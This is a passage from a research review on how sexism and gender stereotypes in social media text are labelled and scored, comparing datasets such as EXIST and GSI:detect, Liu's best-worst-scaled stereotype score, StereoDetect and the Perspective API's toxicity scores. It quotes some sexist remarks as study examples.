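Of the 11,834 tweets in the final collection, 34.2% had sexist content, but 80% of those were reports of sexism. The other 825 tweets, or 7% of the total, were themselves sexist. Reports are common partly because the researchers searched for hashtags that women use to share experiences of sexism, including #balancetonporc, the French counterpart of #MeToo. Counting every tweet with sexist content as an expression of sexism would give a total about five times too high.

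EXIST, by contrast, counts a tweet as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. Labellers then record the author's intention as direct, reported or judgemental. Plaza and colleagues use the same example tweet as Chiril and colleagues, in which a woman dozing on the subway wakes to find a stranger's hand on her leg. The tweet is sexist under the EXIST rule, but under the French rule it is a report of sexism, not a sexist message.

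This difference affects whether a stereotype score counts as correct, because the boss's question about cooking contains a stereotype whether he asks it or his employee quotes it. A score that reacts to the quoted words would be correct under EXIST's labels but wrong under those of Chiril and colleagues. Researchers who want only messages that express sexism can select the EXIST tweets that labellers marked as direct. They can't do this with the 13,023 accounts labelled by Parikh and colleagues, which are all reports.

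### Keeping the disagreement

A majority vote does not show how close the vote was. Since 2023, EXIST has used an approach called Learning with Disagreement, which treats differences between labellers as information about how subjective the judgement is. It keeps every labeller's answer and calculates a soft label, the proportion of labellers who chose each option. If four of six people call a tweet sexist, its soft label for "sexist" is 0.67. Systems can then output probabilities, which score best when they match these proportions.

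EXIST also has a conventional test with a single correct answer. A tweet needs votes from at least four labellers to count as sexist or as not sexist, and the organisers leave out tweets without such a majority. A category such as stereotyping needs only two votes. This low threshold makes sense when a tweet can have several categories, but it produces higher shares than a majority rule would, so EXIST's share of stereotypes is not directly comparable with the 12% from SemEval.

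Kirk and colleagues instead asked labellers to apply detailed written guidelines and set aside their own beliefs, and had experts settle disagreements. This makes the labels more consistent, but a small group decides what counts as sexist. The researchers say their guidelines and labels reflect mostly Western, English-speaking views. They also published each labeller's answers, so others can see where labellers disagreed.

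Soft labels are informative only if the labellers understand the task. A split vote can mean that people have different values, but it can also mean that some of them misunderstood the instructions. Soft labels from the crowdworkers who called nearly every comment sexist would have reflected their lack of training as much as any real difference of opinion. For its 2025 collection of TikTok videos, EXIST replaced crowdworkers with eight trained students, working in pairs of one man and one woman.

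### What close reading finds

Labels show which category a message belongs to, but not how its sexism works. In *You Look like My 14-Year-Old Daughter*, Wang and Ngai (2025) studied how sexism works in 1,118 English tweets posted with the hashtag #everydaysexism between April 2020 and March 2021. Of these, 385 described sexist language that someone had used. Most of the others expressed general frustration with sexism or described sexist behaviour.

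Wang and Ngai sorted the 385 remarks by type. Remarks based on traditional ideas of femininity and masculinity were the most common, with 133 cases, or 35%. Another 108 ignored or belittled women's achievements, and 30, or 8%, were openly abusive, harassing or sexually explicit. They classed 72% of the remarks as indirect sexism, which depends more on assumptions and context than on particular words, so a toxicity score would probably miss most of it.

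A stereotype score would have trouble with some of it too. One doctor keeps a tally of how often people ask her when "the male doctor" is coming. They make no claim about women, but they assume that the real doctor must be a man. A young entrepreneur looking for investment received the reply that gives the study its title. The same words might be harmless from a relative. In another tweet, a woman complains about a council tax bill that names her husband first and gives her his surname, which she had not supplied. The sexism is in how the bill addresses the couple, and no sentence expresses an opinion that anyone could label.

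Wang and Ngai also describe a pattern that appears only across several remarks. One tweet lists words that some men use about women in business, such as "bossy" for assertive, "emotional" for passionate and "weak" for empathetic. Women are thus criticised both for leading forcefully and for showing feeling. The linguist Deborah Tannen calls this a double bind, because whatever a woman does to meet one expectation violates another. Someone who labelled each remark separately might call all of them stereotypes, or none, and would miss the contradiction either way.

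The study's percentages describe only the incidents that people chose to post, and people may have been more likely to share a subtle remark that they wanted others to recognise as sexist, or a shocking one. The tweets also give only one side of each exchange. The classification depends on interpretation, and some of Wang and Ngai's interpretations go beyond what the tweets support. For example, they attribute the high share of indirect sexism to speakers' fear of social disapproval, but the tweets contain no evidence of what the speakers were thinking. The waiter who told a customer that men like beef and women prefer chicken because it has fewer calories may simply have believed it.

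## Scoring the stereotype content of a sentence

A label can record whether a message contains a stereotype, and sometimes which kind. A score can also record what the stereotype claims about women and how strongly the sentence expresses it. For example, "women are kind" and "women are sly" make opposite claims, but a writer could express either one forcefully or in passing. Most measures capture only one of these two properties, so two stereotype scores may have little in common.

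### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe the content of stereotypes with the Stereotype Content Model, which Fiske and co-authors published in 2002. In this model, people judge others, including whole groups, on warmth (how friendly and well-meaning they seem) and competence (how able they seem to act on their intentions). *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) explains that different combinations provoke different emotions instead of one uniform prejudice. People tend to pity a group that seems warm but incompetent and to envy one that seems competent but cold.

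The model predicts that benevolent sexism raises warmth and lowers competence. Calling women purer than men raises warmth because it compliments their character, while treating them as weak or in need of protection lowers competence. Hostile sexism lowers warmth, but its effect on competence varies because some hostile stereotypes portray women as cunning and others as foolish.

The table below applies this reasoning to three made-up sentences, with ratings a reader might plausibly give on a scale from −3 to 3.

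| Sentence | Warmth | Competence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are gentle souls who shouldn't have to worry about money | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Women act sweet until they get what they want | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| The women arrived at noon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patronising sentence has the same average as the neutral one because its praise and condescension cancel out. Separate scores for warmth and competence would therefore detect a difference that a single score for how favourable a sentence is would miss.

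Some benevolent sexism will still be hard to recognise. The questionnaire item "Many women have a quality of purity that few men possess" praises women's character and makes no claim about their abilities, so on warmth and competence it looks like an ordinary compliment. The model also barely covers denials of inequality or remarks on women's bodies. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (Davani, Dev and colleagues, 2025) describes several extensions, one of which splits warmth into morality and sociability, and competence into ability and assertiveness. Nicolas and co-authors (2022) used text analysis to look for dimensions the model doesn't usually cover and found health and appearance among them.

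### From word lists to rated sentences

The simplest way to measure warmth and competence in text is to look up its words in a dictionary of rated words and average their scores. Nicolas and co-authors (2021) built small dictionaries for this purpose, and Mohammad (2025) published one with ratings for more than 42,000 words and phrases. Mohammad used it to calculate the average warmth and competence of words that appear alongside terms for groups, such as "girl" or "immigrant", on social media. Dictionaries suit large collections of text because many of the errors on individual sentences cancel out.

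Dictionaries are much less reliable for a single sentence. In the constructed examples above, "gentle" and "sweet" are both warm words, and neither sentence contains a word that plainly means incompetent. A dictionary would probably rate both sentences as warm and neither as incompetent, although one is an accusation of deceit and the other implies that women can't manage money.

Embedding methods extend the dictionaries to words that nobody has rated. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. Researchers can find the direction that leads from known cold words to known warm ones, and use a new word's position along it as its warmth score. Davani and colleagues report that Fraser and co-authors (2022) developed a computational version of the model for text, and that the stereotypes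 they found compared favourably with those from psychologists' surveys. But embeddings also pick up stereotypes from their training text. Bolukbasi and co-authors (2016) found gender stereotypes in embeddings trained on Google News, so a neutral sentence about a nurse might get a high warmth score because of the occupation alone.

Ayesh and colleagues had people rate whole sentences instead. Their dataset, published in January 2026, contains 1,633 pairs, each pairing an English social media post with a target, the person or group to be rated. The target is women in 313 pairs and a politician in most of the others. They divided warmth into trust and sociability, because a person can seem friendly but dishonest. Between four and seven people rated each pair on each dimension from −3 to 3, and the researchers averaged the ratings. One post asks everyone who believes in a god to leave so that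 the meeting can continue "for the grown ups only". Its ratings for religious people are 0 for trust, −3 for sociability and −3 for competence.

To check reliability, the researchers split the ratings at random into two halves, correlated the average scores from each half, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average correlation was 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 respectively. Competence distinguishes a patronising remark from a compliment, so the least reliable ratings are the ones that matter most for detecting benevolent sexism. One likely reason is that a rating of 0 could mean either average competence or no information about it. Raters had to decide whether a post implied anything about ability before judging how much.

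Competence was also hard for programs to rate. BERTweet, a small language model for tweets that Ayesh and colleagues trained on part of the data, gave the right rating for 36% of the test pairs and came within one point for 86%. Always guessing the most common rating would have come within one point for 60%. GPT-4o, which received instructions but no examples, was right for 34% and within one point for 80%.

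The evidence so far doesn't show that these scores can identify sexist text. Ayesh and colleagues' posts are rated for trust, sociability and competence but not labelled for sexism. Of the 313 pairs about women, 292 come from a collection of opinions on politicians and controversial topics such as abortion, not from everyday remarks about women. Fraser and co-authors' comparison with surveys concerned the content of stereotypes, not sexism. The warm but incompetent profile of benevolent sexism is therefore still a prediction from theory. Researchers could test it by scoring messages that people have labelled as benevolent, hostile or not sexist and checking whether the three groups differ as the model predicts.

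### How Liu ranked 2,976 sentences

Liu's stereotype score measures the strength of a stereotype but not its content, so a sentence that calls women weak could get the same score as one that calls them sly. The score is based on sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which researchers built with crowdworkers to test language models for social bias. Both collections sort sentences into stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, which contradict a stereotype. Liu argues that two labels are too few. StereoSet labels "The musician was very creative" a stereotype and "Those suits can only be made by the Chinese tailor" an anti-stereotype, because people expect the tailor to be Italian, even though the second sentence makes the more sweeping claim.

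Liu took stereotyped sentences about race, profession, gender and religion from the public part of StereoSet. Liu also used CrowS-Pairs, in which each pair contains a sentence about a disadvantaged group and a nearly identical one about an advantaged group. Liu took the first sentence if it expressed a stereotype and the second if the first was an anti-stereotype. Two reviewers then separately reviewed the collection and removed sentences expressing explicit racial discrimination or serious violence. Of the 2,976 sentences that remained, 1,468 concern race, 810 professions, 516 gender and 182 religion.

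This selection affects both ends of the scale. The most extreme sentences are missing from the top, so a model trained on the rest gets no examples of messages that threaten a group with violence. At the bottom, Liu left out StereoSet's unrelated sentences, which express neither a stereotype nor an anti-stereotype. The lowest scores therefore belong to the mildest sentences in two collections about stereotypes, not to ordinary remarks about food or the weather.

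Liu scored the sentences with best-worst scaling, in which annotators see four sentences at a time and pick the most and the least stereotypical, rather than rating each one separately. People find it hard to use a numerical scale consistently, and in an earlier study of sentiment, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that best-worst scaling gave more reliable results than rating scales with the same number of annotations.

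Suppose that a set contains these four sentences, which are all from Liu's collection:

- A: "A male is often abusive to women."
- B: "My mother is very overbearing."
- C: "The schoolgirl was very girly."
- D: "She eventually wants to become a doctor."

An annotator reads four sentences, A, B, C and D, and picks A as the most stereotypical and D as the least. A must then rank above B, C and D, and both B and C must rank above D. The annotator's two choices therefore settle five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

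Liu sampled 8,799 sets of four sentences, which yield 43,995 comparisons. Each sentence appears in about 12 sets on average, grouped with different sentences, so comparisons in other sets help to place B and C relative to each other.

An algorithm called Iterative Luce Spectral Ranking turns the comparisons into scores. It assumes that every sentence has a hidden strength, and that a sentence with strength *s* beats one with strength *t* with probability *s* ÷ (*s* + *t*). A sentence of strength 3 would beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The algorithm looks for the strengths that make the annotators' choices most likely. Liu then puts the results on the scale from −1 to 1. In the published sample, A has a score of 0.35, B 0.02, C −0.02 and D −0.33.

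These scores are relative to the other sentences in the collection. Zero is only the middle of the scale, and the method sets no point at which a sentence becomes stereotypical. Anyone who wants to use the score as a detector has to find a threshold another way, for example by testing it on labelled messages.

### How reliable the ranking is

Liu and nine research collaborators took part in pilot rounds. The first instructions asked for the most and least stereotypical sentences in each set of four, and the annotators found it hard to decide. Liu revised the instructions to say that a stereotype is always about the target group in the sentence, and advised annotators to compare sentences two at a time if they couldn't choose among all four. Two annotators, one of them Liu, then trained together and each judged all 8,799 sets.

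The annotators chose different sentences as the most stereotypical in 1,787 sets, or 20%, and as the least stereotypical in 4,365 sets, or 50%. Two people choosing at random would have differed in 75%. The annotators settled their differences by discussion. The ranking is therefore less certain at the bottom, where a good stereotype score should put most non-sexist messages.

Liu also calculated a separate ranking from each annotator's choices, and the two rankings correlated at 0.896. This probably overestimates how well two independent annotators would agree. Liu's annotators had trained together and judged the same sets, so any quirk in how the sentences were grouped affected both rankings.

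In a second check, Liu split the annotations into two parts 100 times and ranked the sentences from each part. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.727. If each part contains only half the choices, this figure should understate the reliability of the full set, because each ranking is based on less data. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the halves, corrects for this and gives about 0.84. That is good for such a subjective judgement, but the scale still depends on two people's idea of a stereotype.

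Liu then trained three language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to predict the scores, so that new sentences could be scored automatically. Each model was trained on 60% of the sentences. Liu used another 20% to choose the best version of each model and the last 20% to test it. RoBERTa did best, with a correlation of 0.812 between its predictions and the human scores. DistilBERT's correlation also rounds to 0.812, and BERT's was 0.788. RoBERTa's mean squared error was 0.0184, or a typical error of about 0.14. Liu's published sample scores range only from −0.46 to 0.44, so an error of this size can easily reverse the order of two sentences with similar scores but will seldom confuse the top of the scale with the bottom.

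A correlation of 0.81 is close to the estimated reliability of the human ranking, so the models have learned most of what can be learned from the annotators' choices. But the test sentences came from the same two collections of short, written-to-order sentences as the training sentences, so the result doesn't establish that the score works on tweets, to which Liu later applied it.

### What raises a stereotype score

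Sentences about gender and professions have lower average scores than sentences about race and religion. The sentences about gender and professions may be milder, or the annotators may have taken racial stereotypes more seriously. Liu leans towards the second explanation when discussing another test, in which the models scored hate speech about race higher than hate speech about any other group. Liu thinks annotators were more likely to pick a sentence about race as the most stereotypical in its set. If so, the average for gender is low partly because sentences about gender were compared with sentences about race, and a threshold chosen on the whole collection would be too high for remarks about women.

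Liu also retrained the models without the 516 gender sentences and used them to rescore the gender sentences in CrowS-Pairs. The new scores correlated with the original models' scores at 0.86 for BERT, 0.79 for RoBERTa and 0.77 for DistilBERT. Liu emphasises the drop in correlation, because the correlation stayed higher for most other kinds of stereotype. But the scores were still fairly similar even though the retrained models had learned from no sentences labelled as being about gender, so much of a gender score must come from features that stereotypes of different groups share, such as sweeping generalisation or negative wording.

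Negative wording may account for much of a sentence's stereotype score. When Liu scored film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the average stereotype score rose at every step from very positive to very negative reviews in all three models. Liu concludes that people use more stereotypes when they criticise. But film reviews are mostly about films, not social groups, so a simpler explanation is that the scores partly measure criticism itself.

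If they do, the score will work better for hostile sexism than for benevolent sexism. In the published sample, "The mommy is nurturing to her children" fits this pattern. It gets −0.25, although the nurturing mother is one of the most familiar stereotypes of women. But "I like the Japanese because they are all loyal" gets 0.31, so praise doesn't always lead to a low score. That sentence makes a claim about a whole group, while the first describes one mother. A proper test would need more than these two examples and would compare many favourable and unfavourable generalisations about women.

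### Criticism of the source sentences

Blodgett and co-authors (2021) found many faulty items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, list faults in StereoSet, some of them from that study. Some items mix two stereotypes. For example, one describes a painter from Spain as "moody and very creative", which could be about painters or about Spaniards. Others contain grammar mistakes or confuse "there" with "their". Shejole and Bhattacharyya add that some sentences describe a country instead of its people, or have nothing to do with the group they are supposed to concern. One item begins with the claim that all males like to fish, and its anti-stereotype is that some girls like to fish too.

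According to Davani and colleagues, Blodgett and co-authors found that such test collections often have no solid definition of a stereotype, ignore differences in power between groups and define social categories inconsistently.

Liu knew of this criticism and argued that sentences can be unsuitable for testing language models yet useful for measuring the strength of stereotypes. This is partly right. Many of the faults are in how the two sentences of a pair differ, and Liu uses only one sentence from each pair. Best-worst scaling can also correct some errors, because annotators can rank a sentence low if it isn't really a stereotype. "Spain's cities are historic", for example, scores −0.34. But "Bangladesh is a oppressive country", which is about a state and not a group of people, scores 0.20, well above "My mother is very overbearing", and the models are trained on such sentences too.

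Shejole and Bhattacharyya responded to the criticism by building a new dataset, StereoDetect. They define a stereotype by its target group, a relation, an attribute and the community in which people hold the belief. The relation is necessary because the same group and attribute can form opposite claims when linked by "love" or by "hate". They include the community because people in one society may not share a stereotype that is common in another.

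They then rewrote StereoSet's sentences by hand to fit the definition. For example, one original item follows a sentence about film producers with "The creepy people are usually in the movie business." The corrected version, "Producers are usually creepy in their interaction with coworkers", states the whole claim about the group in one sentence. For sexual orientation and gender identity, they took stereotypes from the WinoQueer collection and had GPT-4o write opposites, which people then checked.

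StereoDetect also contains ordinary sentences that mention a group without generalising about it. Shejole and Bhattacharyya took facts from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write false versions of them, so that a detector couldn't treat every mention of a group, or every false statement, as a stereotype. A separate label, "bias", covers opinions about individuals. The dataset has 9,112 sentences under five labels: stereotype, anti-stereotype, bias, neutral with a group mentioned, and neutral without one.

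Older detectors mislabelled some neutral sentences as stereotypes. One, trained on sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, labelled "My dog is cute" a gender stereotype. Another, trained on an extended version of the same data, labelled "Humans eat food" a stereotype. On StereoDetect's test sentences, these two detectors had F1 scores for stereotypes of 0.43 and 0.50. Gemma 2 9B, a language model that Shejole and Bhattacharyya trained on StereoDetect, scored 0.90, and its score was lowest on gender, at 0.86.

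The comparison favours the new model, because its training and test sentences came from the same process. The neutral sentences about groups also come from encyclopedia prose, so a model could learn to tell them from short generalisations without learning much about stereotypes. The F1 of 1.00 for stereotypes about sexual orientation suggests that some of the sentences were easy to tell apart. But these problems do not easily explain the false alarms on sentences about dogs and food. Those errors make it unclear how Liu's models, which also learned from few clearly neutral sentences, would score everyday remarks that merely mention women.

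StereoDetect records whether a sentence is a stereotype, but not how strong the stereotype is. By its definitions, "My mother is very overbearing" would probably count as bias against one person, whereas Liu scores it on the same scale as sentences about whole groups.

### Counting how many people see a stereotype

GSI:detect, a 2026 competition in the Italian evaluation campaign EVALITA, instead measured the degree of a stereotype by the share of annotators who saw one in a text. Its organisers collected 1,010 short Italian texts by hand from social media and information websites. Four annotators, three women and one man, answered yes or no to whether each text "reflects or refers to a gender stereotype". A text can therefore score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

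GSI:detect defines a stereotype as a "pre-constituted, generalised and simplistic opinion" that people repeat without considering individual cases. The organisers point out that gender stereotypes also occur in friendly messages and that people with different backgrounds may disagree about them, so they keep every annotator's answer, as EXIST does. Comandini, Speranza and colleagues (2026), *GSI:detect at EVALITA 2026*, report a kappa of 0.61 for the yes or no answers. All four annotators saw a stereotype in 357 texts, none did in 302, and they disagreed on the other 351 (35%).

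A comment that tells a woman to take a shower and cover up because "Real women cover up" has a value of 1. A joke telling women that their boyfriends will soon go on holiday with their wives has a value of 0.25, because three annotators saw no stereotype in it.

The value measures how widely people recognise a stereotype, not how strong it is. A mild cliché that everyone notices gets 1, while a contemptuous remark that only one annotator recognises gets 0.25. Liu's annotators compared sentences with one another, so their choices are closer to a judgement of strength.

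Four annotators also give only a rough estimate of what a larger group would think. If exactly half of all similar readers saw a stereotype in a text, four of them would still be unanimous, one way or the other, 12.5% of the time. The annotators were all cisgender Italian speakers with at least a master's degree, and the organisers describe them as sensitive to gender issues.

The annotators also assigned one of six categories to each text they thought contained a stereotype. GSI:detect's *Task definition* describes the categories, and Comandini and colleagues give the number of texts in each.

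| Category | What it covers | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Role | What women and men should do and be in society | 137 |
| Personality | Emotional and behavioural traits | 137 |
| Competence | Abilities | 154 |
| Physical | Appearance and personal care | 110 |
| Sexual | Attitudes and behaviour concerning sex | 86 |
| Relational | Behaviour in personal and romantic relationships | 84 |

The categories sort stereotypes by topic, not by how favourable they are, so the claims that women are more caring and that women are more hysterical would both be personality stereotypes. However, the physical and sexual categories, which contain 28% of the categorised texts, cover subjects that warmth and competence describe poorly.

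The sexual category also includes insults with sexual connotations, according to *StereoBusters at GSI:detect* (2026), by Greco, La Quatra and colleagues, who took part in the competition. The annotation guidelines put gendered insults such as *femminuccia* ("sissy") under personality. In Samory and colleagues' terminology, many such insults would be sexist phrasing with no stereotype. A program trained on the Italian texts would therefore learn to give insults high stereotype values, and part of any success in detecting sexism would come from recognising insults.

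### How well programs predict the Italian values

Seven teams submitted programs. The organisers scored each program as 1 ÷ (1 + NMSE), where NMSE is its mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. A perfect program scores 1, and one that gives every text the average value has an NMSE of 1 and scores 0.5.

| Method | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | GPT-5 | 0.70 |
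| Instructions and a few examples | GPT-5 | 0.68 |
| Large language model with further training | Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 |
| Smaller model of the BERT type with further training | UmBERTo | 0.56 |
| Value of 0.5 for every text | none | 0.50 |

Sorokoletova, Musumeci and Nardi (2026) describe the winning program in *DIAG-Sapienza at GSI:detect*. They gave GPT-5 the organisers' definition of a stereotype and asked for a value, a category and a one-sentence explanation. They expected the model to judge more accurately if it had to give a reason, and discarded the explanation afterwards. The program's mean squared error was 0.077, so it was typically off by about 0.28, slightly more than one annotator's vote. It accounted for about 57% of the variation in the values.

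Liu's RoBERTa accounted for about 66% of the variation in its test scores, but this doesn't make it a better model than GPT-5. RoBERTa was tested on short sentences like those it was trained on, while GPT-5 had to interpret real comments. The organisers supplied context for 405 of the 1,010 texts in the collection because they thought readers would need it.

The instructions made a large difference. One team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to imitate the annotators and scored 0.33 at best, far below what it would have scored by giving every text the same value. With 35 example texts in its instructions, the same model scored 0.59. Greco and colleagues had groups of four models stand in for the four annotators. These groups were among their best systems on the 200 development texts, but they scored only 0.57 on the 810 test texts, against 0.63 for a single model that estimated the value directly.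 Since the four annotators' habits were hard to reproduce even on texts from the same collection, a program that fits their judgements may not fit those of other readers.

Choosing a category was also difficult. The organisers measured it with micro-F1, which pools all the texts before calculating F1 and so gives more weight to common categories. They counted only texts in which at least one annotator had seen a stereotype. The best result without examples was 0.65, from Greco and colleagues, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.71 with its 35 examples. Choosing at random scored 0.18.

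Greco and colleagues also tested how much the values depend on the annotators. Four of the researchers, all native Italian speakers, relabelled the 200 development texts using the organisers' guidelines. Their pairwise kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.61, slightly below the official annotators' range of 0.45 to 0.63 on the same texts. One researcher found stereotypes in many more texts than another.

When they discussed the differences, they found that texts arguing against a stereotype had often caused trouble. In one comment, someone writes that daughters who marry and move away also stop calling and visiting, and that "women and men are the same". The writer mentions the belief that daughters stay closer to their parents only to reject it. Under the official question, such a text can count because it refers to a stereotype, even if the writer disagrees with it. Irony and texts whose meaning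 depended on a missing conversation caused similar problems. Greco and colleagues recommend that annotators mark the words that express the stereotype and write down the belief that the text implies.

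## Toxicity scores applied to sexist messages

Liu's stereotype score and the Italian stereotype values come from small research projects, while the toxicity score Liu used for comparison comes from a Jigsaw service that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw did not build the service to detect sexism, but many researchers had used it to study abuse of women before anyone proposed a stereotype score.

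### What the Perspective API predicts

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the Perspective API in 2017. It scores a short text between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for five narrower attributes: severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, threat and profanity. Most researchers use only the toxicity score.

Jigsaw trained the Perspective API models on millions of comments from sources such as the New York Times. Raters marked whether each comment was toxic, and the models learned to predict the share who said yes. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, its target was 0.6, as *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw then rescaled the models' scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, a far higher share than on an ordinary site.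 A final score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of readers would call the comment toxic.

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' instructions required only one of the two. A rater could therefore have marked a polite remark that women are unsuited to engineering as toxic because it would drive women away. Nobody outside Jigsaw can check how often this happened, because the company did not document who the raters were or how they worked.

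Toxicity scores seem to depend most on rude wording. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compares scores from the Perspective API with ratings from study participants. Of the sampled comments that the API scored high and participants rated low, 82% contained profanity, as in "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Of those that the API scored low and participants rated high, the largest group, 39%, were attacks on people's identity.

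Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity model also gave higher scores to text that merely mentioned women. In August 2017 "I am a man" scored 0.20 and "I am a woman" 0.42, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). Most training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Jigsaw had greatly improved the service by 2020. But in studies that used the early scores, some of the apparent success at finding sexism may have come from words such as "woman".

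### Why it became the standard measure

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the API. Of these, 83 compared other detectors with it, 61 used it to grade the output of language models, 50 used it to measure online behaviour for social science, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques.

The popularity of Perspective API has been attributed partly to timing. It appeared in 2017, when online harassment was in the news and Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. It was also free and fast, required no text preparation, and carried Google's name. Once researchers had built it into widely used tests of language models, others had a further reason to choose it, since they could compare their results with earlier ones. None of these reasons is evidence that it measures sexism.

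### The test on the Call Me Sexist messages

Samory and colleagues tested how well the toxicity score identified messages that their crowdworkers had labelled sexist. They balanced the sexist and non-sexist messages, used 70% of them to find the best threshold, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with five random splits. They compared the score with three trained models, the most advanced of which was BERT, and with the crude baseline that looks only for gender words.

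In Samory and colleagues' comparison, the toxicity score did worst of all the methods on every social media dataset. They show its macro-F1 only as a line on a chart, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. They tuned the threshold on similar messages, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the result.

The gender-word baseline did better than expected. It reached a macro-F1 of 73% on the older tweets with their original labels because the two classes differed in topic.

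Differences in topic also explain some of the toxicity score's failure. In the "benevolent" set, sexist tweets scored higher than non-sexist ones, as one would hope. But they scored lower than the non-sexist tweets in the "hostile" set, which contains many furious remarks about people on television. Suppose that typical scores were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Set | Non-sexist tweet | Sexist tweet |
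|---|---|---|
| "Benevolent" | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| "Hostile" | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Within each set, a threshold could separate the sexist tweet from the harmless one, but no single threshold works for both sets. At 0.3 the detector wrongly flags the harmless tweet from the "hostile" set, and at 0.6 it misses the sexist tweet from the "benevolent" set. The score follows the general tone of a conversation, which differs more between the sets than between sexist and non-sexist tweets within either set.

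Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because the toxicity score also did worst on the tweets that Samory and colleagues found by searching for "call me sexist, but". Most of those tweets are civil, so they probably contained little rudeness for the score to detect. Samory and colleagues conclude that toxicity might capture sexist phrasing adequately but not sexist content.

### An AUC worked out by hand

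The published dataset includes a toxicity score for every message, so anyone can see the ranking errors. The tweet "I reckon women's football is more entertaining than men's football" is labelled sexist and scores 0.32. The table compares it with four tweets labelled not sexist.

| Non-sexist tweet | Toxicity | Does the sexist tweet score higher? |
|---|---|---|
| "Raw egg? Is this Rocky IV?" | 0.57 | no |
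| A complaint about the harassment of speakers | 0.38 | no |
| A remark about being tall for a girl | 0.17 | yes |
| A note about a shutdown for maintenance | 0.17 | yes |

The sexist tweet has a higher toxicity score than two of the four other tweets, so the AUC is 2/4, or 0.5, which is chance level. These five rows only illustrate the calculation. With a single sexist tweet, a different choice of rows could have given any result from 0 to 1.

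A sample of 40 rows that includes these five contains four sexist messages and 36 others. The sexist message has the higher score in 85 of the 144 possible pairs of a sexist and a non-sexist message, for an AUC of 0.59. Four sexist messages are still far too few for an estimate. A sexist tweet that calls emotional men's conduct "female behavior" scores only 0.15, lower than 26 of the 36 non-sexist messages. The highest score, 0.96, belongs to a tweet labeled "not sexist" that calls a contestant in a television cooking contest "this bitch" and hopes that the team will "crash and burn".

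That non-sexist label is debatable, since Samory and colleagues give "Basic bitch" as an example of sexist phrasing. Crowdworkers may also never have checked it. They relabelled only 678 of the 7,960 tweets in the "other" set and found eight sexist ones, and Samory and colleagues then treated the entire set as non-sexist. At the same rate, about 90 of the 7,960 would be sexist. If most of those are insults, the labels make the toxicity score look slightly worse than it is.

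### What toxicity scores do detect

Toxicity scores for tweets about one woman show which kinds of misogyny the scores detect. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (Strathern and Pfeffer, 2022) covers the 5,000 most retweeted tweets from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned the account of Amber Heard, the actor who accused her former husband Johnny Depp of domestic violence. It sorts misogynistic tweets into explicit ones, such as insults and calls for punishment, and implicit ones, such as sarcasm and doubts about her motives.

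| Type of tweet | Share of tweets | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit misogyny | 35.6% | 0.572 |
| Implicit misogyny | 30.3% | 0.493 |
| Other | 34.1% | 0.193 |

Strathern and Pfeffer conclude that the API fails on implicit misogyny. On average, though, implicit tweets scored much closer to explicit ones than to the "other" group, in which almost no tweet had a high score. But implicit tweets were spread almost evenly over the scale, and many fell below 0.7, the threshold Google recommended. A platform using that threshold would have left them up. Among the kinds of misogyny, attacks on Heard as a woman had the highest average score (0.619) and sarcasm the lowest (0.356).

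The results also depend on a broad definition of misogyny. One tweet told Heard, "I wouldn't encourage my daughter or sister to do what you did", and scored 0.20. Strathern and Pfeffer treat that score as an API error, but someone else might read the tweet as criticism of one person's conduct. The "other" group was easy to tell apart from the misogynistic tweets because it consisted of neutral tweets, support for Heard and advertising. Samory and colleagues' non-sexist tweets included rude ones, which made their test much harder.

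*Fifty Shades of Bias* (2023) compares the API's scores with human rankings of 1,000 English sentences that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote. Twenty people in India ranked the sentences for gender bias with best-worst scaling, the method Liu used for stereotypes. The rankings correlated at 0.32 with the toxicity score, 0.44 with identity attack and 0.14 with profanity. Based on the squared correlations, toxicity accounts for about 10% of the variation in the rankings and identity attack for about 20%. Researchers who use the API to measure sexism would probably do better with identity attack, although it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The sentences came from a language model instructed to produce biased text, so the results may differ for real messages.

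Toxicity scores look best on collections of hate speech. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. They calculated a separate AUC for messages about women, combined with an equal number of messages drawn from the whole collection. The Perspective API reached 0.94 on long news comments, 0.89 on short social media posts and 0.90 on ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of hateful statements that avoid slurs. It beat the other four services on the social media posts and ToxiGen.

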